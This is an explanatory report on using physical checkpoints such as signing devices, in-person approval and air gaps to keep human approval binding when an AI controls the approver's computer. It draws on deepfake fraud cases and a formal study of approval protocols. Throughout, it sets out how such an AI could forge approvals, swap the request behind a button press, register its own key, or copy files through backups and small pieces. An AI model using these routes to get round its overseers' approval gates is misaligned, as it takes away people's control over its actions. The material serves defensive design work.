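# Physical-world checkpoints as controls over highly capable AI systems

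## What is a physical checkpoint, and why might it matter once AI can fake digital signals?

A physical checkpoint is a step in a procedure that cannot go ahead until a person does something with their body, with a separate device or at a particular place. Examples include pressing the button on a security token, turning up at an office with a passport, turning one of two keys, and carrying a disk by hand to a computer with no network connection. Banks, hospitals, nuclear forces and the organisations that run the internet's core have relied on such steps for decades, mostly to stop fraud and error by people. In AI safety, the concern is instead that an AI could fake a person's approval. Companies let AI systems act on computers and put the riskiest actions behind an approval gate, which blocks an action until a human approves it. If the approval travels as an email, a voice or a tick on a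 screen, an AI that can fake those things could approve its own actions.

Suppose an AI system that does engineering work at a laboratory asks to copy a model's files to an outside company. Anyone who holds those files can run the model, and nobody can recall a copy once it is sent, so the laboratory's head of security has to confirm the request first. She can do this by email, by video call, by pressing a security token or by meeting a colleague in person.

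To fake the email, an AI needs a plausible message from the right address. If it controls the computer on which the colleague reads mail, it can display a message on the screen without sending one. Faking the video call is harder, because the AI must imitate her face and voice in real time and know enough about the laboratory to answer a question or two. But text, sound and pictures are all data, so a good enough imitation could reproduce everything in either confirmation.

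With the token, she presses a button on a small device, which computes a number from the order and a secret stored inside. The AI can't imitate this because the secret never appears in anything the device sends out. It would have to get hold of the device and a way to press the button, get her to press it for an order she has misunderstood, or break the mathematics behind the number. To get approval in the meeting, the AI would need a body, a person willing to pose as her in front of someone who knows her, or enough persuasive skill to make her say yes herself. But if the colleague then types "approved" into a computer that the AI controls, the last step of the approval is digital again, and the AI could fake it.

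A residual control is one that still works even when an AI can forge every signal sent over a network or shown on a computer the AI controls. Emails and video calls don't qualify, but physical tokens and in-person meetings might.

### Four kinds of check

Physical checkpoints come in four basic kinds, which organisations often combine.

| Kind of check | What has to happen | Example | What an AI would need |
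|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A particular person is bodily at a particular place | Confirming the order face to face | A body, or a person to stand in |
| Possession of a device | Someone uses a separate object that only the approver should have | Touching a hardware token | The object and a touch, or a touch given by mistake |
| More than one person | Two or more authorised people each act | Two managers each turning a key | To deceive or recruit every one of them |
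| Separation from networks | Data crosses a gap that only a person can carry it over | Taking files on a disk to an unconnected machine | Someone to carry something across |

Presence and possession provide different evidence. A token press is good evidence that somebody touched the token but poor evidence of who it was. A colleague across the table can see who it is, but this leaves no record that a machine could check later. Requiring more than one person (known in security as the two-person rule when the number is two) is a physical checkpoint only when each of them has to show up in person or bring a device. Otherwise, two managers who each click a button may be looking at the same forged screen. Separation from networks, or an air gap, differs from these checks because it limits what an AI can reach whether or not anybody approves anything.

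### Secret keys and signatures

The token relies on arithmetic that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. The approver holds a secret key, which is a large number, and can give anyone the matching public key. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and the secret key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature without knowing or learning the secret key.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, can be worked by hand. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. To sign the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A colleague who receives the message and signature raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the message, so the holder of the secret key must have signed it. If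 somebody changes the message to 5 in transit, the colleague still gets 4 from the signature, and the check fails.

This toy example is weak because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Anyone who knows those factors can recover the secret. They subtract 1 from each factor, multiply the results to get 20, and find the number that, when multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. That number is 7. A typical real key uses a product more than 600 digits long, and the scheme's security depends on nobody being able to factor it. Real systems also reduce the message to a short numerical fingerprint before signing, so that one signature can cover a whole order, including the files, the receiving company and the date.

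Each recorded meeting gives a forger more of the approver's face and voice to copy, but even a thousand orders bearing the approver's cryptographic signature don't help the forger sign a new one.

All of this holds only while the secret key stays secret. If the key sits in a file on a laptop, an AI that controls the laptop can copy it or use it there. A hardware token is a small device that holds the key and signs only after a physical act such as a touch, so the AI can't copy the key or sign with it through the laptop alone. The token does not ensure that the person touching it knows what she is approving, nor does it determine the exact conditions under which a machine should accept the signature.

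### How good forgery has become

In January 2024, a fraud at Arup, a London-based engineering firm, made deepfakes (synthetic imitations of real people) a concern for finance departments. An employee in the Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious, but put the suspicion aside and joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other staff. They were deepfakes that the fraudsters had made from past video conferences, according to police statements in Construction Management. Over a week, the employee sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers. Arup later told the South China Morning Post that "none of our internal systems were compromised". The fraudsters did not need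 to break into a computer because they could fool an employee who relied on recognising colleagues on a screen.

Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who clones voices for research, told Queen Mary University of London that cloning a voice took "minimal expertise, only a few minutes of voice recordings, and almost no money". How convincing the clones seem depends on what listeners are asked. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners correctly identified the synthetic ones only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

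*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), the largest test so far, collected nearly 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners heard a clone and its original as the same person in 59% of responses, only ten points below the 69% for two genuine recordings of one speaker made on different occasions. The drop from 80% in the earlier experiment to 59% here doesn't show that clones have got worse, because the two experiments used different recordings and different cloning software. In most *VIPBench* trials the listeners did not recognise the speaker, and earlier research finds that people match familiar voices better, so a close colleague may be harder to fool than these averages suggest.

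Other results vary widely. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played scam-call audio to listeners, who were right 37.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The study had only 22 participants and used stock commercial AI voices rather than copies of particular people. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports accuracy between 60% and 80% in a large share of them.

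Suppose a listener catches a clone four times in five, the top of that range. An AI that calls five people, each judging independently, still has a 67% chance of fooling at least one of them (one minus 0.8 to the fifth power). In a well-run organisation, the first person to catch a fake would warn the others, which would lower the AI's chances. But people in these experiments know they are listening for fakes, unlike someone taking an ordinary call from their boss.

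Live video can also be faked. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough to swap a face in real time. They tested a common defence, which is to ask the caller to make random movements while software checks the picture for flaws. The chance that the software rated a randomly chosen fake session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one rose from about 88% when callers sat still to about 99% when they moved. However, one type of movement made one of the two face-swapping tools harder to detect, and the complete system rejected 11% of genuine sessions. The study had only six volunteers, but it suggests that software can, for now, catch many live fakes if it runs on a machine that the forger does not control. That condition holds for a bank facing fraudsters, but it may not hold for a laboratory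 whose own AI runs on the computers used for detection.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley who co-wrote the 2025 voice study, is fairly optimistic about detecting fakes in live calls, because the forger has to produce every frame on the spot. In an interview for Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he described how an impersonator using his number and voice called a lawyer on a sensitive case. The lawyer grew suspicious and called Farid back, and the two agreed on a code word for the rest of the case. Calling back works against an outsider who can fake an incoming call but cannot intercept an outgoing one. It would not help against an AI that controls the phone system.

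Confirming a request digitally may not help, because fraudsters can fake the confirmation too. The chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received what looked like a WhatsApp message from the chief executive of its parent company. Fraudsters then called him in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer to confirm the instruction. The bank lost €95 million, of which about €36 million is still missing, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). In an indictment covered by ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026), US prosecutors allege a larger scheme of the same kind, in which a fake chief executive sent employees to a fake lawyer and companies lost more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129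 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that one defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's part, meant to keep victims from talking to their colleagues. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the script suggests that fraudsters fear such conversations. An employee could have ended the scheme by talking to the person at the next desk, whereas faking a second digital confirmation took the fraudsters only one more phone call.

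### What AI was thought unable to do

If recognition over a network no longer settles who is speaking, something else has to. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most explicit argument about what that could be, although it addresses a different problem, which is how a website can tell that an account belongs to a human being without learning which one. It proposes a digital credential that people obtain through some offline step, such as appearing in person, and that cryptography protects from then on. The proposal assumes that AI cannot convincingly pass as a person offline and cannot get past the best cryptography. Tobin South, a co-author, illustrated the first assumption in MIT News' *3 Questions*: "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", the American office that issues driving licences.

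Most physical checkpoints depend on the same two premises. An in-person meeting depends on the first. A token depends mainly on the second, but also partly on the first, because someone had to hand the device to the right person. Adler and colleagues list hardware security keys, along with live video calls, among measures that often fall short on robustness to AI, inclusiveness or privacy. That makes sense for their purpose, because a key shows a website that the user has a key but is little evidence that the user is human. A laboratory is better placed because it knows which employee received which token.

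Both premises are now in doubt, and how far physical checkpoints can constrain an AI depends on how far each still holds. The first has always been limited, because an AI cannot go to an office but a person can go on its behalf. *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (US Department of Justice, 2026) describes a case in which managers allegedly kept a departed employee on the payroll for years and, when the personnel department asked for a video exit interview, had a recruited impostor use AI to appear with the employee's face. Requiring the interview in person would have defeated the software, but not necessarily a hired stand-in if nobody in the office had ever met the employee.

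The second premise was about what was known at the time. Adler and colleagues wrote in a footnote that no human or AI had a known efficient method for solving certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Either premise could fail without the other. A mathematical breakthrough could make a token worthless without making in-person meetings any less reliable, and a convincing stand-in could attend a meeting but be unable to sign anything without the token.

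## What must an approval step do to hold when the AI controls the computer?

When the head of security presses her token, the signature passes through her computer, which the AI may control, to the server that stores the model's files. The server then has to decide whether to release the files. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically when the server can distinguish her approval from the AI's. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", an approval step that the AI cannot take away from the human. They motivate the work with experiments in which AI systems got past approval gates in widely used products, but the mathematics does not depend on how the systems did it.

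### Who can send what to whom

The model has up to four parties. H is the human. P is the platform, the computer she works on. The AI controls all of P, so it decides what appears on her screen and what leaves the machine. S is the service, which carries out the action once it has proof of approval. For a payment, this would be the bank's server, and in the laboratory it is the file server. H and S cannot communicate directly. The optional fourth party, T, is a trusted entity, a device or place outside the AI's control through which she can send her approval. It might be a secure chip, a small device she carries or a bank branch.

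Each channel from one party to another gets one of four labels, according to what the AI can do to the messages on it.

| Label | Can the AI read the messages? | Can the AI forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure (ins) | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic (auth) | Yes | No |
| Confidential (conf) | No | Yes |
| Secure (sec) | No | No |

Anyone can read a notice behind locked glass, but only the keyholder can change it, so the notice is authentic. A locked letterbox is confidential because only the owner can read the letters inside, even though anyone can drop one in.

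The AI can also delay or drop messages on any channel, so the model does not guarantee that an approval arrives. For a file release, a lost approval does little harm because the files stay where they are. Losing an order to shut the AI down would matter a great deal, because the order works only if it arrives.

Breckenridge and colleagues require two properties of an approval protocol. Completeness means that if everyone follows the procedure and the human approves, the service gets a proof that passes its check. Approval-binding means that nobody can produce a valid proof for a message unless the human received a request for that same message and approved it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a server could be complete by accepting everything or approval-binding by refusing everything.

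Under the definition of approval-binding, the AI can start any number of requests and interleave them. It can also interfere during enrolment, so a protocol fails if the AI registers its own key in the user's name. The AI can even choose which requests she approves, because the protocol only has to ensure that the service accepts nothing she didn't approve, not that she approved wisely.

### Why nothing works if everything passes through the AI's computer

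If there is no trusted entity, everything the human sees and sends goes through the platform. Any approval procedure, whether it uses passwords, emailed codes or security questions, specifies what the human should do at each step, and the AI can run a program that follows those instructions in the human's place.

During enrolment, the AI gives this stand-in program everything the platform should show her and treats the program's answers as if she had typed them. If the procedure calls for a password, the program picks one, and the service registers it. Later, the AI requests the files. The service sends back a request for approval, and the AI has the program answer yes and sends that answer to the service.

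The service has now received exactly the messages it would have received from a real human who followed the procedure and agreed. Completeness requires it to accept those messages in the honest case, and it can't tell the two cases apart, so it accepts them here too. But the real human never saw the request, so the protocol is not approval-binding. Therefore, without a trusted entity, no complete protocol is approval-binding (Theorem 4 in the paper).

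The proof doesn't rely on any weakness in the human. It holds even if she can compute digital signatures in her head, because the AI's program could make its own key and enrol it in place of hers. The AI doesn't need to be especially clever either, since it only has to follow the written procedure.

It does rely on the parties sharing no secrets at the start. Enrolling the approver before the AI controls anything would give them a shared secret, but this helps only if something outside the platform also ties her "yes" to a particular action. A password set up then would stay secret only until she first typed it. A printed list of single-use codes would last longer, but nothing ties a code to a request. She could type one to approve a harmless transfer on her screen, and the AI could use it to authorize a transfer of the model's files instead.

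### What the trusted entity has to provide

Even with a trusted device, the AI could pose as the human to the device, or as the device to the service. Breckenridge and colleagues prove, in Theorem 7, that a complete and approval-binding protocol exists exactly when both impersonations are ruled out. To keep the AI from posing as the human, either the device must be able to show her something the AI can't read, or she must be able to send the device something the AI can't forge. To keep the AI from posing as the device, either the service must be able to send the device something the AI can't read, or the device must be able to send the service something the AI can't forge.

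In symbols, write ℓ(T→H) for the label on the channel from the trusted entity to the human, and likewise for the others. The conditions are:

- Human side: ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}
- Service side: ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}

Both lines must hold, and the proof of this reuses the stand-in program. If the human side fails, the AI can read everything the device shows the human and forge everything she might send back, so its stand-in can answer the device. If the service side fails, the AI can also run a copy of the device, and the service registers the copy's key.

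In the face-to-face meeting, the colleague who hears the head of security's answer is the trusted entity. The human side holds, but the service side fails if the colleague passes the answer on through a computer that the AI controls. The service side would hold if the colleague signed the order with a suitable device, or walked to the file server and used a keyboard connected only to that server.

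To show that the conditions are also sufficient, Breckenridge and colleagues give procedures that work whenever they hold. One way to enrol takes two steps:

1. The device creates a secret key and a matching public key, and sends the public key to the service on a channel the AI can't forge.
2. The service records the public key.

Approval then goes as follows:

1. The service sends the request to the platform, which displays it.
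2. If the human agrees, she enters the request on the device, using an input the AI can't operate.
3. The device signs what she entered, and the signature returns to the service through the platform.
4. The service checks the signature against the request and the public key.

Suppose an approver wants to release files to Company A and the AI is trying to send them to Company B. The AI can display anything on the computer, but the device signs only what she enters, and a signature on "Company A" fails the check for "Company B". Although the AI carries the signature to the service, it can only deliver it or lose it.

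Another procedure works for a device with a private screen but no buttons. The device displays the request with a fresh code, such as "Company A, 4821", and the approver types both into the platform if she agrees. By the time the AI sees the code, she has already approved that request, and the code won't work for any other. With either procedure, the service could still accept an old approval a second time, so each request also needs a number that never repeats.

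### What you see is what you sign

Typing a whole request into a small device is tedious, and most devices have a single button instead. Pressing the button signals approval but doesn't identify the request being approved. If the only description of the request is on the AI's screen, the AI can show the user an order naming Company A while sending the device one naming Company B, and the user's press signs the wrong order. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore label the channel from a button as insecure when there is no trusted display, even though the AI can't press the button. If the device's own screen shows the message it is about to sign, the button is as secure as a keypad.

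Security engineers call this principle "what you see is what you sign", and it long predates AI agents. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020), from the industry body behind the standard for security keys, distinguishes checking whether a user is involved in a transaction from confirming that the transaction is the one the user intended. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (Kiljan, Vranken and Eekelen, 2016) studies a variant called "what you enter is what you sign", in which the customer enters the payment details by hand. European payment rules apply the same idea by requiring the code that approves a remote payment to depend on the amount and the payee, so that changing either one invalidates the code.

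In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built and tested a gateway, on a machine the AI can't reach, that writes the approval request from the actual command instead of from the AI's account of it. A simulated approver compared each request with the original task. Misleading descriptions succeeded 54% of the time when the AI wrote the request and 3% of the time when the gateway did. When 15 language models acted as approvers, the gateway raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%, although they also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. In one example, an AI asked to email a report to the user's boss added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the AI's description and refused the gateway's. No people took part, so the results show how much accurate information helps an approver that reads the request, but not how often a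 person would read it.

In the same experiments, a second device had no measurable benefit over a confirmation drawn by trusted software on the AI's own computer. This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, because the comparison assumed that the software drawing the confirmation was still trustworthy, while Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the AI has taken over the whole machine. A laboratory that could guarantee that this software stayed trustworthy on every computer could avoid the cost of separate devices. But that guarantee gets harder to give as AI gets better at finding flaws in software, which is the argument for separate devices.

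### Attestation, and owners who give the key away

The enrolment procedure above needs a channel from the device to the service that the AI can't forge, but no such channel exists at the start. Everything the device sends goes through the computer the AI controls, so the AI could create its own key and send it as the device's.

Attestation lets the service check that the key is held in the device and not by the AI. The manufacturer builds the device to sign a statement about any key it creates, covering where the key was created and whether it can leave the device. The service checks that statement against the manufacturer's public key. YubiKeys (a common brand of security key), Ledger wallets (small devices for approving cryptocurrency payments) and most phones can do this. Without attestation, the service can't rule out that the AI holds the key, so the channel counts as insecure however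 good the device is.

So far we have assumed that the human is honest, meaning that she follows the procedure and doesn't hand her approval to the AI. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol weak if it works under this assumption, and strong if it works even when she tries to hand her approval over. She might do so because she is tired of being asked, because the AI has talked her into it, or because she wants to blame the AI afterwards.

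Attestation alone can't stop an owner from giving her key to the AI. Many cryptocurrency wallets can display a recovery phrase, a list of words that lets the owner rebuild the key if the wallet is lost. If she types that phrase into the AI's computer, the AI can produce signatures identical to hers. The service can rule this out only if the attestation also states that the owner cannot extract the key.

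| Key inside the device | Owner follows the procedure | Owner hands approval to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | Fails | Fails |
| Attested, owner can extract it | Holds | Fails |
| Attested, owner cannot extract it | Holds | Holds |

Breckenridge and colleagues apply the last row strictly. If the owner can register a second device and let the AI run it, they count the key as one she can give away, even though it never left the first device. Their rule also forbids backups, so anyone who loses the device has to enrol again.

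A strong protocol doesn't prevent the approver from approving something harmful, but it makes it much harder for her to claim later that the AI approved it without her. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems but doesn't specify what would count as evidence of it. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that such signatures could serve, although they are evidence of approval, not of attention. The approver could also lend the device to someone else, which only a fingerprint or face check at every approval would prevent.

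### One request, four devices

Suppose again that the head of security intends to release the files to Company A, but the AI wants them to go to Company B.

An emailed code meets neither condition. The service sends a short number to her inbox and waits for someone to type it in. The AI controls the computer she reads her mail on, so it can read the number. Keeping the AI out of her inbox would help a little, but she still couldn't tell from the number which company it was for.

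A FIDO2 security key is a small device with a button and no screen. The service can trust that an approval came from the device, because its key is attested and cannot leave. But the user has to rely on her computer to tell her what her touch will approve, so an AI that controls the computer can display Company A, send the device the request for Company B, and wait for her to touch it. Security keys are very good at stopping an outsider with a stolen password from logging in, but on their own they can't secure the approval of particular actions on a computer that an AI controls.

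The bank card reader, an older and clumsier device, does better. It is a handheld unit with a keypad, a small screen and no connection to the computer. The customer inserts a bank card, enters a PIN and the details of the payment, and copies the resulting code into the computer. If the laboratory issued such cards, she would enter Company A, and the code would be useless for Company B. The reader needs no attestation from a manufacturer, because the bank itself writes the key into the card and delivers the card by a route that avoids the customer's computer. But the customer could leave the card in a reader plugged into the computer and tell the AI the PIN, so the protocol is only weak. The bank also holds the card's key, so the code could not prove to an outsider that she, rather than the bank, produced it.

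A signing device with its own screen, such as the Wultra Talisman, shows the request for Company B on a display that the AI can't alter. The approver sees the wrong name and declines. If the name is right, she enters her PIN on the device, which signs the request with an attested key that she can't extract. This protocol is strong, but such devices are fairly new. *SDD*, a 2021 paper on confirming transactions, noted that no FIDO2 device then available had trusted display hardware.

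Breckenridge and colleagues classify several other devices in the same way. The results below combine their table with the reasons they give.

| Trusted entity | Human side | Service side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | Fails | Fails | Neither |
| App that generates six-digit codes | Fails | Fails | Neither |
| FIDO2 security key | Fails, no screen | Holds | Neither |
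| World app | Fails, the AI can simulate a tap | Holds | Neither |
| Push-approval app | Holds | Fails, the service receives no attestation | Neither |
| Bank card reader | Holds | Holds if the owner is honest | Weak |
| Wultra Talisman | Holds | Holds | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with the Countersign app | Holds | Holds | Strong |
| Phone with the Countersign app | Holds if the operating system is intact | Holds | Strong |

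The World app stores a credential that people get by having an iris scanned. The credential is evidence that a human exists, but not that the human has read a particular request. Although the app displays a description of the request, the proof it returns doesn't cover that text. Of the methods that fail, push-approval apps such as Duo Mobile, which send a prompt to the user's phone, come closest to working. A company that trusted Duo to do all the checking honestly could get strong protection on Android, though it couldn't verify that Duo had done so.

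### Turning a phone into a trusted entity

Few people own a signing device with a screen, so Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign, a prototype that runs on Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets. Its core code is small, at about 1,000 lines for the service and about 150 for each app. They tested all three versions on real devices.

On Android, the phone creates the key inside secure hardware that can't export it, and sends the public key to the service with a chain of certificates that leads back to Google. The service can use the certificates to check that the genuine Countersign app created the key and that the hardware requires a fingerprint or face check before every signature. With each approval, the app also fetches a new statement from Google about the condition of the phone's operating system. To approve a request, the user reads it in the app and touches the sensor.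 The sensor's reading goes straight to the secure hardware, so other software on the phone can't fake it.

The screen is the weak point. The secure hardware records that a finger matched, but not what was on the screen at the time. The phone's ordinary operating system draws the request. Countersign stops other apps from drawing over it, but an AI that had taken over the operating system could show the approver anything. Google's statement about the phone offers only partial protection, because the underlying check runs when the phone starts up and would miss a break-in since the last restart. The iPhone version is weaker still, because Apple's attestation does not cover whether someone has tampered with the operating system, and the service has to rely on the app's report that the key requires a face or fingerprint.

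Breckenridge and colleagues justify treating the user's computer as compromised partly by arguing that language models can find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems. That argument also exposes a weakness in relying on phones, which run operating systems too. A phone is still an improvement on the computer because the AI has to break into a second, better-protected machine, but this only makes the attack harder, and the protection could shrink as AI improves. The Ledger version avoids the problem because a secure chip controls or checks everything that reaches the screen and buttons, and the AI can't run code on the device. However, it requires buying a device for every approver.

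Phones once came closer to having a trusted display. *Android Protected Confirmation*, from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, describes a feature of that name in which an isolated part of the processor handled the whole confirmation, including drawing the message and signing a record of what it had drawn. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, the feature is now deprecated because it was expensive to maintain and few developers adopted it. They urge phone makers to bring back something like it.

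Apple already has some of the parts needed for such an approval step. It designed the double press of the iPhone's side button that confirms a payment so that even software with full control of the operating system can't fake it. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) discusses a camera warning light that Apple draws on the laptop's screen and prevents malicious software from covering. Tsai (2026), in *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing*, quotes Apple's promise of a "tamper-resistant signal" whenever a device's sensors are fully active. An approval display would have to protect whole sentences that differ every time, whereas a warning light needs only a few pixels and has one meaning.

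### What the proofs take for granted

Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the service is honest, meaning that the AI does not control it and that it carries out exactly the action the human approved. This is reasonable for a bank, whose servers are far from the customer's laptop, but much less safe in an AI laboratory, where the AI may write the server's software or run on the same machines. An AI that can edit the program that checks signatures can delete the check instead of forging a signature. The paper lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a local service on isolated hardware, with a trusted entity that is also out of the AI's reach. In the file server example, the server would run on a separate machine that the AI can send requests to but can't administer or update.

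They also assume that the AI can't physically operate a device. They concede that a determined owner could build a machine to press the button, but argue that she would then struggle to claim she knew nothing about it. That is a good argument for holding her responsible, but it does less to prevent the action, and nothing if the AI can get a robot or a willing person to press the button without her. They also assume in their mathematics that digital signatures can't be forged, which is less safe to assume now that AI has found weaknesses in cryptography that is in use.

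The last big assumption is that the human reads and understands the request. In the formal model, she has approved a message if it reached her and she said yes, even if she barely glanced at it. Even a careful reader can fail if the device displays something no human could interpret. Ledger acknowledges this problem with "blind signing", in which the wallet shows a transaction's raw data. The display is faithful, "as long as you don't mind not understanding what's on your screen". For the head of security, this would be like seeing a request to release file 7f3a91 to address 10.4.0.18.

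The usual remedy is software that turns the data into plain language, but then the approver has to trust the translation. Trezor's *Clear Signing*, from a rival wallet maker, argues that this works only if outsiders can inspect the code that does the translating. Bitkey's *screens are not a panacea*, from a company that sells a different kind of wallet, doubts that checking long strings of characters on a tiny screen gives people much protection. Both firms are promoting their own designs, but Bitkey's complaint has some merit. A trusted display is most useful when the request is short enough to fit on it and names things the approver recognises. "Send Model 4 to Company B" meets both conditions, unlike a 2,000-line change to the laboratory's software.

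Requests that are clear individually can still mislead in combination, because an AI could delay some approvals or change the order of others so that individually harmless steps add up to something harmful. Breckenridge and colleagues leave this attack out of their model. The service has to guard against it, for example by including the expected state of the system in the request and refusing to act if that state has changed.

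### No other way to the same result

Even a perfect approval step controls only the actions that pass through it. If a file server requires a signature from the head of security, the AI can still get the same files from a backup disk that it can read. Breckenridge and colleagues leave the choice of which actions need approval to the service, so their theorems don't cover this case. Kodathala and colleagues state that approval cannot stop effects that the policy already allows.

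The general rule is complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and the course notes *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* call it the core of access control today. The 1975 paper uses the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, so that someone has a chance to judge whether the access is needed. This is close to a modern approval gate. The paper also warned that even systems designed with security in mind contained flaws that "provide paths that circumvent the intended access constraints", and that nobody had a complete method for excluding them.

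Guidance for AI agents now includes the same rule. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what business agents may do, states that an agent must not get around a refusal by using another tool or another agent, and that the system should check permissions again whenever one agent hands work to the next. It also places enforcement in ordinary software outside the model, because the AI might not follow an instruction not to look for another route.

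For the laboratory, complete mediation means listing every way a copy of the model could leave the building. The list would include the file server, the backups, the machines that run the model for customers, and the accounts of engineers who can log in to any of these. It would also include sending the files in many small pieces, each below the size that triggers a request for approval. A signature requirement on the file server doesn't block the other routes, so the laboratory has to close them or put a similar check on each.

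Some ways around an approval step go through the approval system itself. Push-approval apps often let a user who has lost a phone fall back on a text message, so the approval is only as secure as the text message. Anyone who can enrol a new device in the head of security's name can approve anything she can, and anyone who can edit the list of actions that need approval can remove the file release from it. Enrolling devices and editing the list therefore both need a check at least as strong as the one on releasing the files.

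## When do hardware tokens hold, and when do they approve the wrong thing?

Security keys with no screen can't secure the approval of individual actions on a computer that an AI controls, but companies issue them by the thousand to keep impostors from logging in. Whether a key suits either job depends on what it signs when someone touches it.

### What a touch signs

Two standards, known together as FIDO2, govern how these keys work. CTAP covers the messages between a computer and a key. WebAuthn, published by the web standards consortium W3C as *Web Authentication* (2026), covers the messages between a website and a browser, and the data that the key must sign.

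When the head of security registers her key with the laboratory's login page, the key creates a new secret key for that site alone and gives the site the matching public key. Later logins go as follows:

1. The site sends a challenge, a long random number that it accepts only once.
2. Her browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page that is open. It sends the key a numerical fingerprint of this record, together with the site's name.
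3. The key looks for a secret key that belongs to that site's name, and refuses if it has none.
4. She touches the key. Some sites also require a PIN or a finger scan.
5. The key signs, and the browser sends the signature and the record to the site.
6. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the record contains the right challenge and the site's own address.

The signature has this form:

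signature = Sign(secret key, A ‖ H(C))

Here C is the browser's record, H is the function that reduces it to a numerical fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A is a record that the key itself writes, containing a numerical fingerprint of the site's name, a counter and a row of yes-or-no flags. The "user present" flag is 1 if somebody touched the key. The "user verified" flag is 1 if the key also checked a PIN or a finger.

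An attacker who records a signature can't reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. A fake login page fails because the token has no secret key for that page's address. Even if the token did sign, the real site would reject the signature because the signed record would contain the wrong address. A hurried employee can easily miss an extra hyphen in a domain name, but the token requires an exact match.

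The touch proves that somebody touched the registered device after the site issued this challenge, but much less about who that was or what they intended. W3C defines the presence test as a yes or no that can't identify anybody. Checking a PIN shows only that the user is the same one as last time, and two people who know the PIN count as one user. W3C's definition of consent "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", and users commonly indicate consent by touch, but no flag records whether anybody read the prompts. In an ordinary login, neither A nor C describes an action. If the key has no display, W3C leaves it to the computer to show the prompts.

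The address in the browser's record is only as reliable as the browser. The browser can be trusted when the threat is a fake website, but an AI that controls the computer also controls the browser. It can wait until the user expects to touch her key, then use that touch to approve a request of its own. It could also display an error message so that she touches the key again and signs a second request. The signature would be for the genuine site, and nothing in it would look wrong.

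Not every WebAuthn login involves a separate device, either. The standard allows ordinary software to take the place of the key, and many passkeys (the everyday name for these credentials) sync between a user's phone and laptop. One of the flags in A indicates whether the credential can be backed up this way, but software could falsify that flag or the "user present" flag. A site that wants a physical checkpoint therefore has to ask for attestation from the device's maker.

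### How tokens have done against real attacks

The best-known comparison dates from the summer of 2022, when attackers texted staff at several technology companies links to copies of their employers' login pages. One target was Twilio, which sells messaging services to other businesses. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), hundreds of messages went to current and former employees, some of whom typed their passwords into the fake pages. The attackers used the passwords to get into internal tools, and from there into the accounts of 209 Twilio customers and 93 users of Authy, the company's app for login codes.

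On 20 July, similar messages reached at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects website traffic, in less than a minute. The attackers had registered the fake page's address less than 40 minutes earlier. The page sent whatever people typed straight to the attackers, and it also asked for a six-digit login code, which they could have used before it expired. Cloudflare (2022) reported that three employees entered their passwords. But there were no codes to steal, because Cloudflare required a security key for every application. The attackers tried to log in with the correct passwords but couldn't get past the key.

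The comparison alone is fairly weak evidence, because the two companies differed in more than their keys. Cloudflare's login records are better evidence, since they show that the attackers had correct passwords but couldn't log in without a key. Twilio evidently drew the same conclusion, because it then gave FIDO2 tokens to all its employees.

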